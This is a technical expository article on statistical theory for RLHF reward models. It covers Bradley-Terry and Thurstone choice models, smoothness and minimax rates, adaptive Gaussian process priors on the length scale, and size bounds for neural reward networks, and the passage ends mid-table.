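# Reward models that adapt to the unknown complexity of human preferences

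## Preference data, smoothness and the problem of choosing complexity

A reward model is a function that gives an answer a numerical score. It is central to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for training AI systems on goals that nobody knows how to write as a formula. People compare pairs of answers, developers fit the reward model to their choices, and a training algorithm then adjusts the system so that its output scores higher. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the modern form of the method to two groups who proposed it independently in 2011, and describes uses in robotics, games, image generation and large language models.

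Anyone who fits a reward model must choose how complex to make it. A model that is too simple misses real distinctions in people's preferences, while one that is too flexible fits noise in the data. The best choice depends on the smoothness of the true reward, the unobserved score that the method assumes underlies people's choices, and nobody knows that smoothness in advance. Statisticians have studied the same problem for decades in regression, where each observation is a noisy measurement of the unknown function, and they have procedures that choose a suitable complexity from the data alone. Preference data are less informative, because each record shows only which of two answers won, not a score, and the records come from people who disagree. Most of the relevant theorems concern regression, so it is often unclear how far they apply to preference data.

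### From one comparison to a score

People who read the same prompt and the same two answers do not always pick the same one. Kaufmann and colleagues collect figures from early language-model projects. Researchers judging summaries agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and paid labelers on an instruction-following task agreed about 72.6% of the time, even after screening. Because people disagree, a model of their choices has to predict the probability that a person will pick each answer.

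The Bradley-Terry model does this with the logistic function. Writing r for the reward,

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a difference of 1 gives 0.73 and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, credit the idea to Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and its formal statement to Bradley and Terry in 1952. If every pair were equally hard and people chose independently, 73% agreement would mean that the better answer wins about 84% of the time (0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73), a reward difference of roughly 1.7.

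In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, had reached a similar formula by another road. He supposed that a specimen, say a sample of handwriting, makes a slightly different impression each time an observer looks at it, and that the observer prefers whichever specimen makes the better impression at that moment. In his simplest case the impressions have a normal (Gaussian) distribution, with equal spread for every specimen and no correlation within a pair. The distance between two specimens is then √2 times the normal deviate of the observed proportion of choices. The √2 appears because the variances of the two fluctuations add. Taking the spread of the difference as the unit absorbs it and leaves the Thurstone model in its usual modern form,

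P(A preferred to B) = Φ(r(A) − r(B)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives both formulas from the same model of an annotator, who judges each answer by its true reward plus a personal deviation and picks the higher total. If the difference between the two deviations follows a logistic distribution, the result is Bradley-Terry; if it is Gaussian, the result is Thurstone. After rescaling, the two curves lie within about 0.01 of each other everywhere, so moderate preferences hardly distinguish them. But the tails differ. At a reward difference of 4, the Thurstone model gives the worse answer about one chance in 30,000 of winning, while the matching logistic curve gives it about one in 900. A single careless click on an easy pair therefore shifts a Thurstone fit much more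 than a Bradley-Terry fit.

### What choices leave undetermined

Both formulas depend only on the difference r(A) − r(B). Adding 5 to every reward leaves every predicted probability unchanged, so no number of comparisons can reveal the absolute level. Statisticians say that the reward is identifiable only up to an additive constant, and they remove the ambiguity by convention. Fang and colleagues mention forcing the scores to sum to zero or setting one chosen score to zero.

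The ambiguity is wider when rewards depend on prompts. If every comparison is between two answers to the same prompt, adding a different amount b(x) to the rewards of all answers to each prompt x does not change the predicted comparisons. It does not affect the choice among answers either. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) relies on the fact that subtracting any b(x) from the reward leaves the resulting policy (the rule by which the system picks its answers) unchanged, and its estimation bound controls errors in reward differences rather than in rewards. Comparisons between answers to different prompts, which Sun and colleagues recommend, would put the prompts on a common scale and leave only one overall constant free.

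The unit of reward is arbitrary too. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a "rationality coefficient" that multiplies the reward and represents how precisely a labeler chooses. Doubling the coefficient and halving every reward gives the same probabilities, so researchers cannot estimate the coefficient without a separate reward whose values they already know. Large reward differences are hard to measure even when the unit is fixed. In the analysis by Sun and colleagues, an error in the estimated choice probability p produces an error in the reward difference about 1/(p(1 − p)) times as large. That multiplier is 4 for an evenly matched pair and about 100 when one answer wins 99% of the time.

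All of this assumes that a true reward exists. Fang and colleagues point out that no assignment of scores can reproduce a cycle like rock-paper-scissors, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. Among N items there are N(N − 1)/2 pairwise probabilities, and the Bradley-Terry model describes them with N − 1 numbers. Using so few numbers makes the model learnable, but it also leaves some patterns of preference that the model cannot represent, however flexible the reward function is.

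### From separate scores to a function

The Bradley-Terry model originally estimated one score for each competitor, which works when competitors meet often. Sun and colleagues give the example of a public chatbot leaderboard that ranked 130 language models from more than 1.7 million comparisons. In reward modelling, by contrast, each answer typically appears in a single comparison, so N answers come with N/2 comparisons, while estimating N separate scores from random pairings takes at least on the order of N log N. Even with enough comparisons, a list of scores would not include scores for new answers.

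The remedy is to make the reward a function of features. A language model represents each prompt and answer as a vector of d numbers, called an embedding, and the reward model maps that vector to a score. Sun and colleagues scale the embedding to lie in the cube [0,1]^d and treat the reward as an unknown function on the cube. Data about one answer can then be used to estimate the rewards of answers with nearby vectors, provided that nearby vectors have similar rewards.

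Smoothness makes the proviso exact. Write β for the smoothness of a function and k for the largest whole number strictly below β. Shen and Ghosal (2014), in *Adaptive Bayesian procedures using random series priors*, state the standard Hölder condition for a function f of one variable: its derivatives up to order k exist and are bounded, and the k-th derivative satisfies

|f^(k)(x) − f^(k)(y)| ≤ C |x − y|^(β − k)

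for some constant C and all x and y. (With several inputs the same condition applies to the partial derivatives.) For β = 1, k is 0 and the condition limits the steepness of the function. The absolute value |x|, with its sharp corner, passes at β = 1 and at nothing higher. For β = 2 the slope itself must change at a limited rate, which excludes corners. For β = 1/2 the function may be infinitely steep at points, as √x is at zero. A function with a jump satisfies the condition for no positive β.

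Smoothness in this sense depends on both the reward and the embedding. The same human preferences may vary gradually over one model's embedding vectors and abruptly over another's, which is one reason to doubt that any single β would suit all preference data.

### How much detail to fit

We first consider regression, where the data are n noisy observations of an unknown function. One common method approximates the function by a sum of J standard curves, such as waves of increasing frequency, and estimates a coefficient for each. A larger J allows a more detailed fit.

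With too few terms the sum cannot follow the function (underfitting). For a β-smooth function of one variable the remaining gap is about J^(−β). With d inputs, J terms provide only about J^(1/d) in each direction, and the gap is about J^(−β/d). With too many terms the coefficients chase noise (overfitting): each adds about 1/n to the squared error, so noise contributes √(J/n). Setting the two errors equal gives the best number of terms,

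J ≈ n^(d/(2β + d)),

and an error of about n^(−β/(2β + d)).

No other method improves on that exponent. Stone (1980), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Estimators*, proved that the exponent is optimal for regression and for estimating probability densities. Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, extended the result to the error over the whole domain. For the largest error at any point, (log n)/n replaces 1/n. Statisticians call this the minimax rate, the fastest rate at which the worst error over all β-smooth functions can shrink. Ignoring constants, the rate at n = 10,000 is as follows.

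| Smoothness β | Inputs d | Best number of terms | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 22 | 0.046 |
| 2 | 1 | about 6 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 10 | about 2,200 | 0.46 |

A wrong guess about β noticeably reduces accuracy. If the function has β = 1 but the statistician fits six terms, believing β = 2, the gap is about one sixth, or 0.17, more than three times the achievable 0.046. If the function has β = 2 but the statistician fits 22 terms, assuming β = 1, noise contributes about 0.047, nearly double the achievable 0.025.

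Higher dimension increases the error far more. At β = 1, halving the error takes 8 times as much data with one input and about 4,000 times as much with ten. Reaching an error of 0.046 with ten inputs would take 10^16 observations. Language-model embeddings often have thousands of coordinates, and at d = 4,096 the formula gives an error of 0.998, so 10,000 observations give almost no information about the worst function in the class. If reward models on such vectors predict new choices at all well, the true reward must have some structure beyond smoothness, such as dependence on only a few combinations of coordinates.

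### Priors, posteriors and adaptation

A Bayesian approach starts from a prior, a probability distribution over functions that expresses which ones are plausible before any data arrive. Bayes' rule turns the prior into the posterior by reweighting each function by its likelihood, the probability that the function gives to the observed data. Theorists suppose that one fixed function generated the data and ask how quickly the posterior concentrates around it. The posterior contracts at rate ε_n if, for some large enough constant M, the posterior probability of all functions farther than M·ε_n from that function tends to zero as the sample size n grows. Some proofs use a tempered posterior, with the likelihood raised to a power below one. Agapiou, Castillo and Egels (2026), in *Leveraging tails for adaptation*, use one for technical simplicity and expect most of their results to hold for the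 ordinary posterior as well.

Every prior has a built-in smoothness, α. In an idealised regression problem with one input, Agapiou and colleagues give random coefficients to a series of standard curves, with the k-th coefficient shrinking like k^(−1/2−α). If the coefficients are Gaussian, the posterior contracts at rate n^(−α/(2α+1)) when α is at most β, and at n^(−β/(2α+1)) when α is larger. Only α = β achieves the minimax rate. For n = 10,000, the rate is 0.16 when α = 2 and β = 1. When α = 1 and β = 2, it is 0.046, although 0.025 was possible. These are nearly the errors that came from fitting six terms or 22, because fixing α in a Gaussian prior in effect fixes how many coefficients are fitted to the data.

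An adaptive procedure avoids that decision because its error shrinks at the minimax rate for every smoothness β in a given range, usually up to a power of log n, without using the value of β. Van der Vaart and van Zanten (2009), in *Adaptive Bayesian Estimation Using a Gaussian Random Field with Inverse Gamma Bandwidth*, proved this over every β > 0 for one fixed prior, a Gaussian process with a random length scale. At realistic sample sizes, "optimal up to a logarithmic factor" can be a weaker guarantee than it seems. Their bound multiplies the minimax rate by log n to the power (4β + d)/(4β + 2d). With β = d = 1 and n = 10,000, that factor exceeds 6 and raises 0.046 to about 0.3. They say the power may not be the best possible, and the bound does not predict the actual error.

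There are several alternatives to the Bayesian approach. Lepski's method computes estimates with increasingly wide averaging windows and keeps the widest one that agrees, within the noise, with all the narrower ones. Lepski, Mammen and Spokoiny (1997), in *Optimal Spatial Adaptation to Inhomogeneous Smoothness*, let the window vary from place to place, which gives optimal rates even for functions that are smooth in one region and rough in another. Thresholding expands the data in wavelets (short, localised waves) and sets to zero every coefficient too small to tell from noise. Model selection fits models of several sizes and chooses among them with a penalty for size. Cross-validation chooses the setting that best predicts data left out of the fit. Speckman (1985), in *Spline Smoothing and Optimal Rates of Convergence in Nonparametric Regression Models*, showed that a generalized form of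 cross-validation achieves the minimax rate for smoothing splines, which are flexible piecewise polynomials, when the errors are normal. Agapiou and colleagues consider comparing many neural network architectures particularly demanding in computation, which is part of the appeal of a prior that adapts within a single fit.

The theorem of van der Vaart and van Zanten covers yes-or-no labels, including comparisons between two answers, with either the logistic or the normal curve. However, applying it directly to reward models means treating each pair of answers as one point with 2d coordinates instead of d. At β = d = 1 and n = 10,000, doubling the coordinates worsens the rate before logarithms from 0.046 to 0.1. A proof that gives the better rate has to use the fact that the same function r scores both answers. Sun and colleagues raise the same objection to applying earlier neural-network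 theory for classification unchanged.

The second caution is that adaptive estimation from a fixed set of comparisons doesn't guarantee adaptive performance in a system that gathers its own comparisons and is judged on every answer along the way. In a bandit problem, a learner picks one action after another and is judged by its cumulative regret, the total shortfall against always picking the best action. *Smooth Bandit Optimization* (2020) cites a proof by Locatelli and Carpentier that adaptation in this setting is impossible without further assumptions, because a learner that does well on smoother reward functions must do worse than the optimum on rougher ones.

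### Three meanings of "Gaussian"

The word "Gaussian" enters preference learning in three places, and evidence against one of them says little about the others.

The prior over reward functions may be a Gaussian process, in which the rewards of any finite set of answers have a joint normal distribution. This prior describes which reward functions are plausible but does not determine how people choose, so van der Vaart and van Zanten can combine the same Gaussian process with logistic or normal choice probabilities. A poorly matched Gaussian prior typically slows learning, as in the example with α and β, but more data gradually make up for the mismatch.

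The Thurstone model assumes that the noise in a single choice is Gaussian. Thurstone hardly regarded this as an assumption when one observer judges the same specimens repeatedly, because he defined the psychological scale as the one on which that observer's impressions are normally distributed. He thought the definition could be tested, since a scale built from one specimen's fluctuations should also fit those of the others. He admitted that he had not proved this and had adopted the normal curve because it agreed closely with the data. If the curve is wrong, the estimated differences between answers stay distorted however many comparisons are collected, although the ranking of the answers may still be correct.

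Finally, the values of different people may have a Gaussian spread around a common centre. Thurstone treated this as a separate case and called it an assumption, which he thought safe as long as the judges do not fall into camps that like or dislike particular features of a specimen. The formula looks the same as before, which makes it hard for reward modelling to tell the cases apart. In the derivation by Sun and colleagues, each annotator is perfectly consistent and all the randomness comes from which annotator receives the pair; they remark that a fixed judgement with a random outcome on each occasion leads to the same model. The two accounts describe very different populations, but data with one label per pair cannot separate them. If half the annotators favour A by 3 units of reward and the other half favour B by 3, each half picks its favourite 95% of the time under Bradley-Terry. The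 pooled result is an even split, so a model with a single reward function scores the two answers as equal, just as it would if no annotator had a preference.

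## Gaussian process preference models and the length scale

*Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Chu and Ghahramani, 2005) puts a Gaussian process prior on the reward and assumes Gaussian noise in each choice. Much of the later Bayesian work on preferences builds on this model. The model's level of detail depends mainly on one number, the length scale, which the fitting procedure estimates from the comparisons.

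### The prior and the likelihood

A Gaussian process prior needs a mean and a kernel, which is a function that gives the prior covariance between the rewards of any two answers. Chu and Ghahramani set the mean to zero and use the Gaussian kernel

K(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / (2ℓ²)),

where x and x′ are the feature vectors of two answers and ℓ is the length scale. Two answers a distance ℓ apart have a prior correlation of 0.61, and at a distance of 3ℓ the correlation is only 0.01. A long length scale therefore favours rewards that change slowly across the feature space, while a short one allows many separate peaks and dips.

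For the choices they use the Thurstone model with the noise written out:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / (√2 σ)).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each answer's reward. The kernel gives every reward a prior variance of 1, so σ measures how inconsistent the choices are relative to the spread of rewards. Because the unit of reward is arbitrary, one could instead fix σ and estimate the prior variance.

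### Fitting the model

Suppose there are m comparisons among n distinct answers, and hold ℓ and σ fixed for the moment. Write r for the vector of n unknown rewards, K for the matrix of their prior covariances, and z_k for the winner's reward minus the loser's in comparison k, divided by √2 σ. The most probable rewards minimise

S(r) = −Σ ln Φ(z_k) + ½ rᵀK⁻¹r.

The sum is large when the rewards make the observed choices improbable, and the other term is large when nearby answers have very different rewards. Chu and Ghahramani prove that S is convex, so a standard method such as Newton's cannot get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the global one.

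The posterior is not Gaussian, because the likelihood is not. Laplace's approximation replaces it with a Gaussian centred at the minimum r̂, with the same curvature there. If Λ is the matrix of second derivatives of the sum, the approximate covariance is (K⁻¹ + Λ)⁻¹. The predicted probability that a person prefers A to B is Φ((μ_A − μ_B)/s), where μ_A and μ_B are the posterior mean rewards and s² is 2σ² plus the posterior variance of r(A) − r(B). For answers unlike anything in the data, the means return to zero, so the predicted probability returns to one half.

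That leaves ℓ and σ. A full Bayesian treatment would give them a prior and average over it, which Chu and Ghahramani thought might cost too much computation in practice. They instead choose the values with the highest marginal likelihood, the probability of the observed choices averaged over all reward functions in the prior. Laplace's approximation gives

P(data | ℓ, σ) ≈ exp(−S(r̂)) · |I + KΛ|^(−1/2).

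The first factor is larger for settings under which plausible rewards explain the choices well. The determinant penalises flexibility because it grows with the number of independent ways in which the data can move the rewards away from the prior. Gradient ascent then finds a maximum, but it may be only a local one, so Chu and Ghahramani recommend trying several starting points.

### What comparisons reveal about the length scale

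A single comparison contains no information about ℓ. With a zero-mean prior, either answer is equally likely to win, so the marginal likelihood is one half for every length scale.

Two comparisons can be informative about the length scale. Suppose A beat B and C beat D, where C closely resembles A and D closely resembles B. If every reward has prior variance 1 and √2 σ = 1, the exact marginal likelihood is 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π), where ρ is the correlation between the two noisy reward differences.

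- If ℓ is very short, all four rewards are independent, ρ is 0 and the marginal likelihood is 0.25.
- If ℓ is long enough to link A with C and B with D, but not A with B, then ρ is close to 2/3 and the marginal likelihood rises to 0.37.
- If ℓ is so long that all four rewards are nearly equal, both choices are coin flips and the value falls back to 0.25.

Had D beaten C, the middle length scale would have scored 0.13, lower than both alternatives. So the length scale is estimated from whether similar pairs produce similar choices. If similar pairs agreed 73% of the time, the rate at which researchers agreed in one early summarisation project, about 20 unrelated matches of this kind would make the middle length scale ten times as likely as the other two. But most answers in reward-model data appear in only one comparison, so nearly all the evidence about ℓ has to come from different answers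 that lie close together, and the features determine which answers are close.

### Tests and computing costs

Chu and Ghahramani tested the model on five regression data sets. They turned numerical targets into comparisons by letting the item with the higher target win, so the labels contained no human disagreement. Training sets had between 100 and 1,000 pairs, each test used 20,000 pairs, and they repeated each experiment 20 times. They compared the model with a support vector machine, a classifier that separates winners from losers, and chose its settings by cross-validation. The Gaussian process had the lower average error on all five data sets, and the difference was statistically significant on three. On data about computer processors, for example, it mispredicted 12.1% of pairs, compared with 15.3% for the support vector machine.

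They also tried a kernel with a separate length scale for each feature, which can switch off irrelevant features by making their length scales very long. On Boston house prices, with 13 features and 700 pairs, this cut the error from 12.9% to 10.4%. On a chemical data set with 27 features and only 100 pairs, the error rose from 14.4% to 16.6%, a change about as large as the variation between repetitions. A language-model embedding would need thousands of length scales, which would presumably increase the risk of overfitting.

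In another test, Chu and Ghahramani derived comparisons from experts' grades of 201 documents, which rated relevance to a medical query on a three-level scale. The Gaussian process and the support vector machine were about equally accurate. Both used a linear kernel, which has no length scale, so we can learn little about adaptation from this result. The Gaussian process did have an advantage in computing time. The support vector machine's time grew roughly as the number of pairs to the power 2.2, while the Gaussian process's time hardly changed, because it scales as n³, where n is the number of distinct items, and n never exceeded 201.

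This advantage disappears when every answer is new. With 50,000 comparisons between 100,000 different answers, n³ is 10^15, and the fitting procedure needs about that many operations each time it evaluates the marginal likelihood. Gaussian process models are better suited to robotics, where people usually supply far fewer comparisons. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, learns Gaussian process rewards for robots from people's comparisons of two trajectories and develops a way to choose informative comparisons to ask for next. Chu and Ghahramani had suggested using the posterior uncertainty in a similar way.

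### The exact posterior

Laplace's method approximates an asymmetric posterior with a symmetric distribution. Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga (2021), in *Preferential Bayesian optimisation with Skew Gaussian Processes*, proved that the true posterior is a skew Gaussian process. At any finite set of answers from the data, its density is the Gaussian prior density multiplied by a normal cumulative distribution function that is larger for rewards consistent with the observed choices. They conclude that Laplace's method "usually provides a very poor approximation".

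Laplace's approximation is less accurate when choices are more consistent. Suppose A wins a single comparison with B, and rewards are measured in units of the noise in their difference. If the prior standard deviation of r(A) − r(B) is √2, the exact posterior gives a 20% chance that B has the higher reward, and Laplace's approximation gives 23%. If the prior standard deviation is 10, so that most choices are almost deterministic, the exact posterior gives 3% and the approximation gives 27%. The exact model then predicts that A would win a repeat of the comparison 96% of the time, while the approximation predicts 72%. The gap is large because the posterior peaks near the point where the likelihood levels off, but most of its probability lies far beyond that point. If annotators pick the better of two language-model answers 84% of the time, the rewards differ by about one noise unit, which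 is much closer to the first case. The errors could still add up over many overlapping comparisons.

Benavoli and colleagues draw rewards from the exact posterior by adding two random components, a Gaussian and a second Gaussian restricted to the region that agrees with the data. Simple rejection sampling for the restricted part would take exponentially longer as comparisons accumulate, so they use a sampler that never rejects a draw and whose computation is again of order n³. In their experiments on preferential Bayesian optimisation, which searches for the best option by asking for comparisons, optimisation converged faster and took less computing time with the exact posterior than with Laplace's approximation.

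The choice of ℓ is still approximate, because the exact marginal likelihood is the probability that m correlated normal variables all fall below given thresholds, which takes too much computation for large m. Benavoli and colleagues therefore split the comparisons into b random blocks, of 30 comparisons each in their experiments, and maximise a lower bound equal to the sum of the blocks' marginal likelihoods minus (b − 1). With a zero-mean prior, no block can have a marginal likelihood above one half, so with two or more blocks the bound is never positive and gives no useful information about the true value. Maximising it is the same as maximising the sum of the block values, which ignores all relations between comparisons in different blocks and gives most weight to the blocks that the model already fits best.

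### Why a fixed prior smoothness does not adapt

*A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) gives the ability to adjust model complexity to the data as one reason to use Gaussian processes. It also explains that the kernel encodes assumptions about smoothness. These two points are compatible only if the data can change the kernel, because a Gaussian process with a fixed prior smoothness α does not adapt.

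The reason is easiest to see in the white-noise model, the idealised regression problem in which Agapiou and colleagues compare priors. The noise in each observed coefficient has variance 1/n and the k-th coefficient has prior variance k^(−1−2α), so the posterior mean multiplies the k-th observation by

n k^(−1−2α) / (1 + n k^(−1−2α)).

This factor is close to 1 for small k and drops below one half once k exceeds n^(1/(2α+1)). The posterior therefore fits about n^(1/(2α+1)) coefficients and shrinks the rest towards zero, regardless of the data. If the true function has smoothness β, this shrinkage contributes an error of about n^(−β/(2α+1)), and noise in the fitted coefficients contributes about n^(−α/(2α+1)). The contraction rate is the larger of the two. Agapiou and colleagues describe the Gaussian rate for overly smooth priors as sharp and credit it to 2008 work by Castillo and by van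 der Vaart and van Zanten.

For β = 1 and n = 10,000, ignoring constants:

| Prior smoothness α | Coefficients fitted | Error from lost detail | Error from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 22 | 0.046 | 0.046 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.27 | 0.02 |

In this example, assuming too much smoothness requires more data than assuming too little. Reducing the error to 0.046 would take about 215,000 observations with the α = 1/2 prior and about two billion with the α = 3 prior.

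Chu and Ghahramani used the Gaussian kernel, which produces infinitely smooth functions at every length scale. In the white-noise formula, the exponent β/(2α+1) goes to zero as α grows. That formula doesn't cover the Gaussian kernel exactly, but the remedy is the same: make the prior rougher as data accumulate. For one input, van der Vaart and van Zanten cite their earlier result that a length scale of about n^(−1/(2β+1)) makes the prior suitable for β-smooth functions. At n = 10,000 that is 0.046 for β = 1 and 0.16 for β = 2, so the right length scale depends on the unknown smoothness.

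### A random length scale

Van der Vaart and van Zanten solve this by making the prior's length scale random. They draw a function W from a Gaussian process with a fixed Gaussian kernel, independently draw a positive number A, and set r(x) = W(Ax). Increasing A compresses a larger region of W's domain into the unit cube, which makes r more irregular, so 1/A acts as the length scale. They give A^d a Gamma distribution, where d is the number of inputs, so the density of A falls roughly like exp(−D·A^d) for some constant D.

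This tail works for every β. To obtain an error of ε, the proof requires the prior to give probability at least exp(−nε²) to functions within ε of the truth. At the minimax rate, ε = n^(−β/(2β+d)), so nε² = n^(d/(2β+d)). A suitable length scale is about n^(−1/(2β+d)), so A^d is also about n^(d/(2β+d)). The prior probability of a good length scale therefore shrinks about as fast as the proof allows, whichever β is true. With β = d = 1 and n = 10,000, this probability is about exp(−22), or one in 3.6 billion, ignoring constants and logarithms, but the data can still overcome it. The same tail also makes needlessly short length scales improbable, which is necessary to rule out overfitting in the proof.

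For certain infinitely smooth functions the same prior achieves a rate of n^(−1/2) times a power of log n.

This theorem does not directly cover preference models used in practice, for two reasons. First, it concerns a posterior that averages over length scales, while Chu and Ghahramani pick a single value. Picking one value may still work, since Agapiou and colleagues note that Gaussian processes can also adapt with suitably estimated hyperparameters. Second, a guarantee for the true marginal likelihood would not automatically extend to Laplace's approximation or to a sum over blocks.

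The other gap, the doubling from d to 2d coordinates when the theorem is applied to pairs, looks avoidable. A Gaussian process prior on r induces one on the difference g(A, B) = r(A) − r(B), as Benavoli and Azzimonti explain. The theorem as stated does not cover this induced prior, because it requires the same prior variance everywhere and g has zero variance when A and B coincide. However, the proof depends on how closely the prior approximates the true function in the worst case, and an error of at most ε in r causes an error of at most 2ε in g. The bounds for d inputs should therefore carry over with different constants and give the adaptive d-dimensional rate for choice probabilities, at least for randomly sampled pairs. This argument is only a sketch, and it does not cover reward differences.

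### Priors on the number of terms and on smoothness

Shen and Ghosal let the number of terms vary instead of the length scale. In their prior, they draw J, the number of standard curves in the sum, and then draw J coefficients. The probability of J must fall roughly exponentially as J grows, as it does for the geometric and Poisson distributions. Given J, the coefficients may be normal, which makes the prior a mixture of simple Gaussian processes, but other distributions work too.

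The theorem covers regression, classification and other kinds of data, and its bound depends on the distribution chosen for J. For waves in one dimension, a Poisson prior gives the minimax rate times (log n)^(β/(2β+1)), and a geometric prior adds a further factor of √(log n). At β = 1 and n = 10,000, the bound is about 0.10 for the Poisson prior and 0.30 for the geometric prior. The geometric prior's bound equals the bound for the random length scale. These are upper bounds, so they do not prove that the Poisson prior predicts better. In Shen and Ghosal's simulations, random series and Gaussian processes had comparable accuracy.

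An alternative is to put a prior on smoothness itself. Shen and Ghosal (2012), in *MCMC-free adaptive Bayesian procedures using random series prior*, gave two reasons to avoid this. Earlier methods of this type first computed the best number of series terms for each smoothness level, but theory gives that number only up to an unknown constant. These methods also adapted only to a discrete or countable set of smoothness levels.

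Li and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Transformers as Bayesian In-Context Experimenters*, prove that the posterior contracts at the minimax rate, up to logarithmic factors, whenever the true β lies in a known range. Their prior draws α from a density that is bounded above and away from zero on that range, then draws Gaussian coefficients whose variances shrink like k^(−1−2α/d). The posterior only has to concentrate on values of α that give nearly the minimax rate, which it can do without identifying β.

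The theorem concerns experiments that estimate an average treatment effect by giving each participant one of two treatments and recording a numerical outcome. Li and Simchi-Levi can use a Gaussian model for the outcomes even when the noise is not Gaussian, because least squares still estimates the correct average. But comparison labels are zeros and ones, so least squares would estimate the probability that A beats B, and converting that probability into a reward difference requires the correct choice curve.

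### Where one length scale is not enough

All these repairs assume that one level of smoothness describes the whole function. Agapiou and colleagues cite two results showing that even properly rescaled Gaussian processes can fail. Agapiou and Wang (2024) showed that they can fail to adapt to functions that are smooth in some places and rough in others, and Giordano and co-authors (2022) showed that they can fail on compositional functions, which are built from steps that each use only a few inputs.

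A function with one jump illustrates the problem of uneven smoothness. Suppose a statistician has n observations, divides the interval into J equal bins, and averages the observations in each. The bin containing the jump adds about 1/J to the squared error and noise adds J/n, so the best choice is J = √n and the error is about n^(−1/4), or 0.1 at n = 10,000. If the bins could be narrow near the jump and wide elsewhere, about 13 would be enough and the error would be nearer 0.04. A single length scale in a Gaussian process imposes the same compromise, because making it short enough for the jump makes the estimate noisier everywhere else.

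Giving each feature its own length scale does not help here, because each length scale still applies across the whole space. It also does not solve the compositional problem in general. If the reward depends only on the sum of ten features, it has one effective input, but all ten features affect it, so the model cannot drop any of them.

### Theories that take the kernel as given

Recent theoretical work on reward learning with kernels mostly studies how fast a learner can succeed when the kernel already suits the reward. The usual assumption is that the reward lies in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space. This is a set of functions built from weighted sums of the kernel centred at different points, with a norm that measures how large and irregular each function is.

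Bhatia, Guo and Steinhardt (2023), in *Reward Learning as Doubly Nonparametric Bandits*, model both rewards and policies in this way. Their learner chooses which policies to ask about by minimising a bound on the final policy's shortfall. It receives noisy measurements of the true reward and fits the reward by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on the norm. The resulting rate depends mainly on the eigenvalues of an operator on the two function spaces, and therefore on the kernels. The feedback is numerical, which makes the problem easier than learning from comparisons.

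Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026), in *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, study learning from comparisons. In each of K episodes, the learner runs two policies from the same starting state and receives one preference label, which follows the Bradley-Terry model applied to the difference in total reward. The analysis assumes a known kernel, a reward with norm at most 1, and a known exponent b such that the kernel's jth eigenvalue shrinks at least as fast as j^(−b). For Matérn kernels, a common family with adjustable smoothness ν, b = 2ν/d + 1, where d is the input dimension.

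These assumptions are stronger than assuming a Gaussian process prior with the same kernel. Pavlovic and colleagues point out that functions drawn from a Gaussian process almost surely lie outside the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space. For a Matérn kernel on d-dimensional inputs, a function in that space must have about d/2 more derivatives than a typical draw, or about five more when d = 10.

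Their bound on total regret is of order K^(1−e), up to logarithmic factors, with e = (b − 1)²/(2b(b + 1)). For ν = 5/2 and one input, e is about 0.30, and halving the bound on average regret takes roughly ten times as many episodes. With ten inputs, e falls to 0.033, and halving the bound takes about a billion times as many episodes. These figures assume that the learner already has the right kernel. Locatelli and Carpentier's impossibility result for bandits suggests that this assumption would be hard to drop here.

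## Neural reward models whose size is set from a known smoothness

Reward models for language models are usually neural networks rather than Gaussian processes. A network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function. Its depth is the number of layers, its width is the number of units in the largest layer, and its parameters are mostly the weights in those sums. A bigger network can represent more detail, so width and depth control the level of detail, as the length scale does in a Gaussian process. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) proves how fast a network of suitable size learns from comparisons, but the suitable size depends on the smoothness β.

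### Two sources of error

Their theorem concerns prompts described by d numbers between 0 and 1, a fixed menu of answers, and N comparisons. They choose the network r that maximises the average log-likelihood

l̂(r) = (1/N) Σ log g(yᵢ, r(sᵢ, aᵢ) − r(sᵢ, bᵢ)),

where sᵢ is the prompt in comparison i, aᵢ and bᵢ are the two answers, yᵢ is the outcome, and g is the probability of that outcome. The Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models both fit this form, as do some models that allow ties. Luo and colleagues remove the arbitrary constant by making the rewards of all answers to a prompt sum to zero. They also assume that each answer's true reward is a bounded, β-smooth function of the prompt.

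Write l(r) for the expected log-likelihood on new comparisons, r* for the true reward and r̂ for the fitted network. No reward function has a higher expected log-likelihood than r*, and the shortfall of r̂ satisfies

l(r*) − l(r̂) ≤ 2 sup |l(r) − l̂(r)| + inf [l(r*) − l(r)],

where the supremum and infimum run over all networks of the chosen size. The supremum is the stochastic error, the largest gap between a network's performance on the sample and its expected performance. The infimum is the approximation error, which remains even for the best network of that size. As with the number of terms in regression, a larger network increases the stochastic error and reduces the approximation error.

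Luo and colleagues keep the network's width fixed as the data grow and let its depth increase with a whole number M. Ignoring constants and logarithms, their bound on the stochastic error is M/√N and their bound on the approximation error is M^(−2β/d). These bounds are equal when M = N^(d/(2d+4β)), which makes both N^(−β/(d+2β)).

### Where the theorem needs β

The formal theorem prescribes

width = 114 (⌊β⌋ + 1)² d^(⌊β⌋+1),

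depth = 21 (⌊β⌋ + 1)² M ⌈log₂(8M)⌉,

where ⌊β⌋ is β rounded down, ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, and M is the value that balances the two errors. The width therefore depends only on the whole-number part of β, while the depth changes with its exact value. For d = 10 and N = 16,384, the sizes that Luo and colleagues used in their experiments, the formulas give:

| Assumed β | Width | Depth | Parameters |
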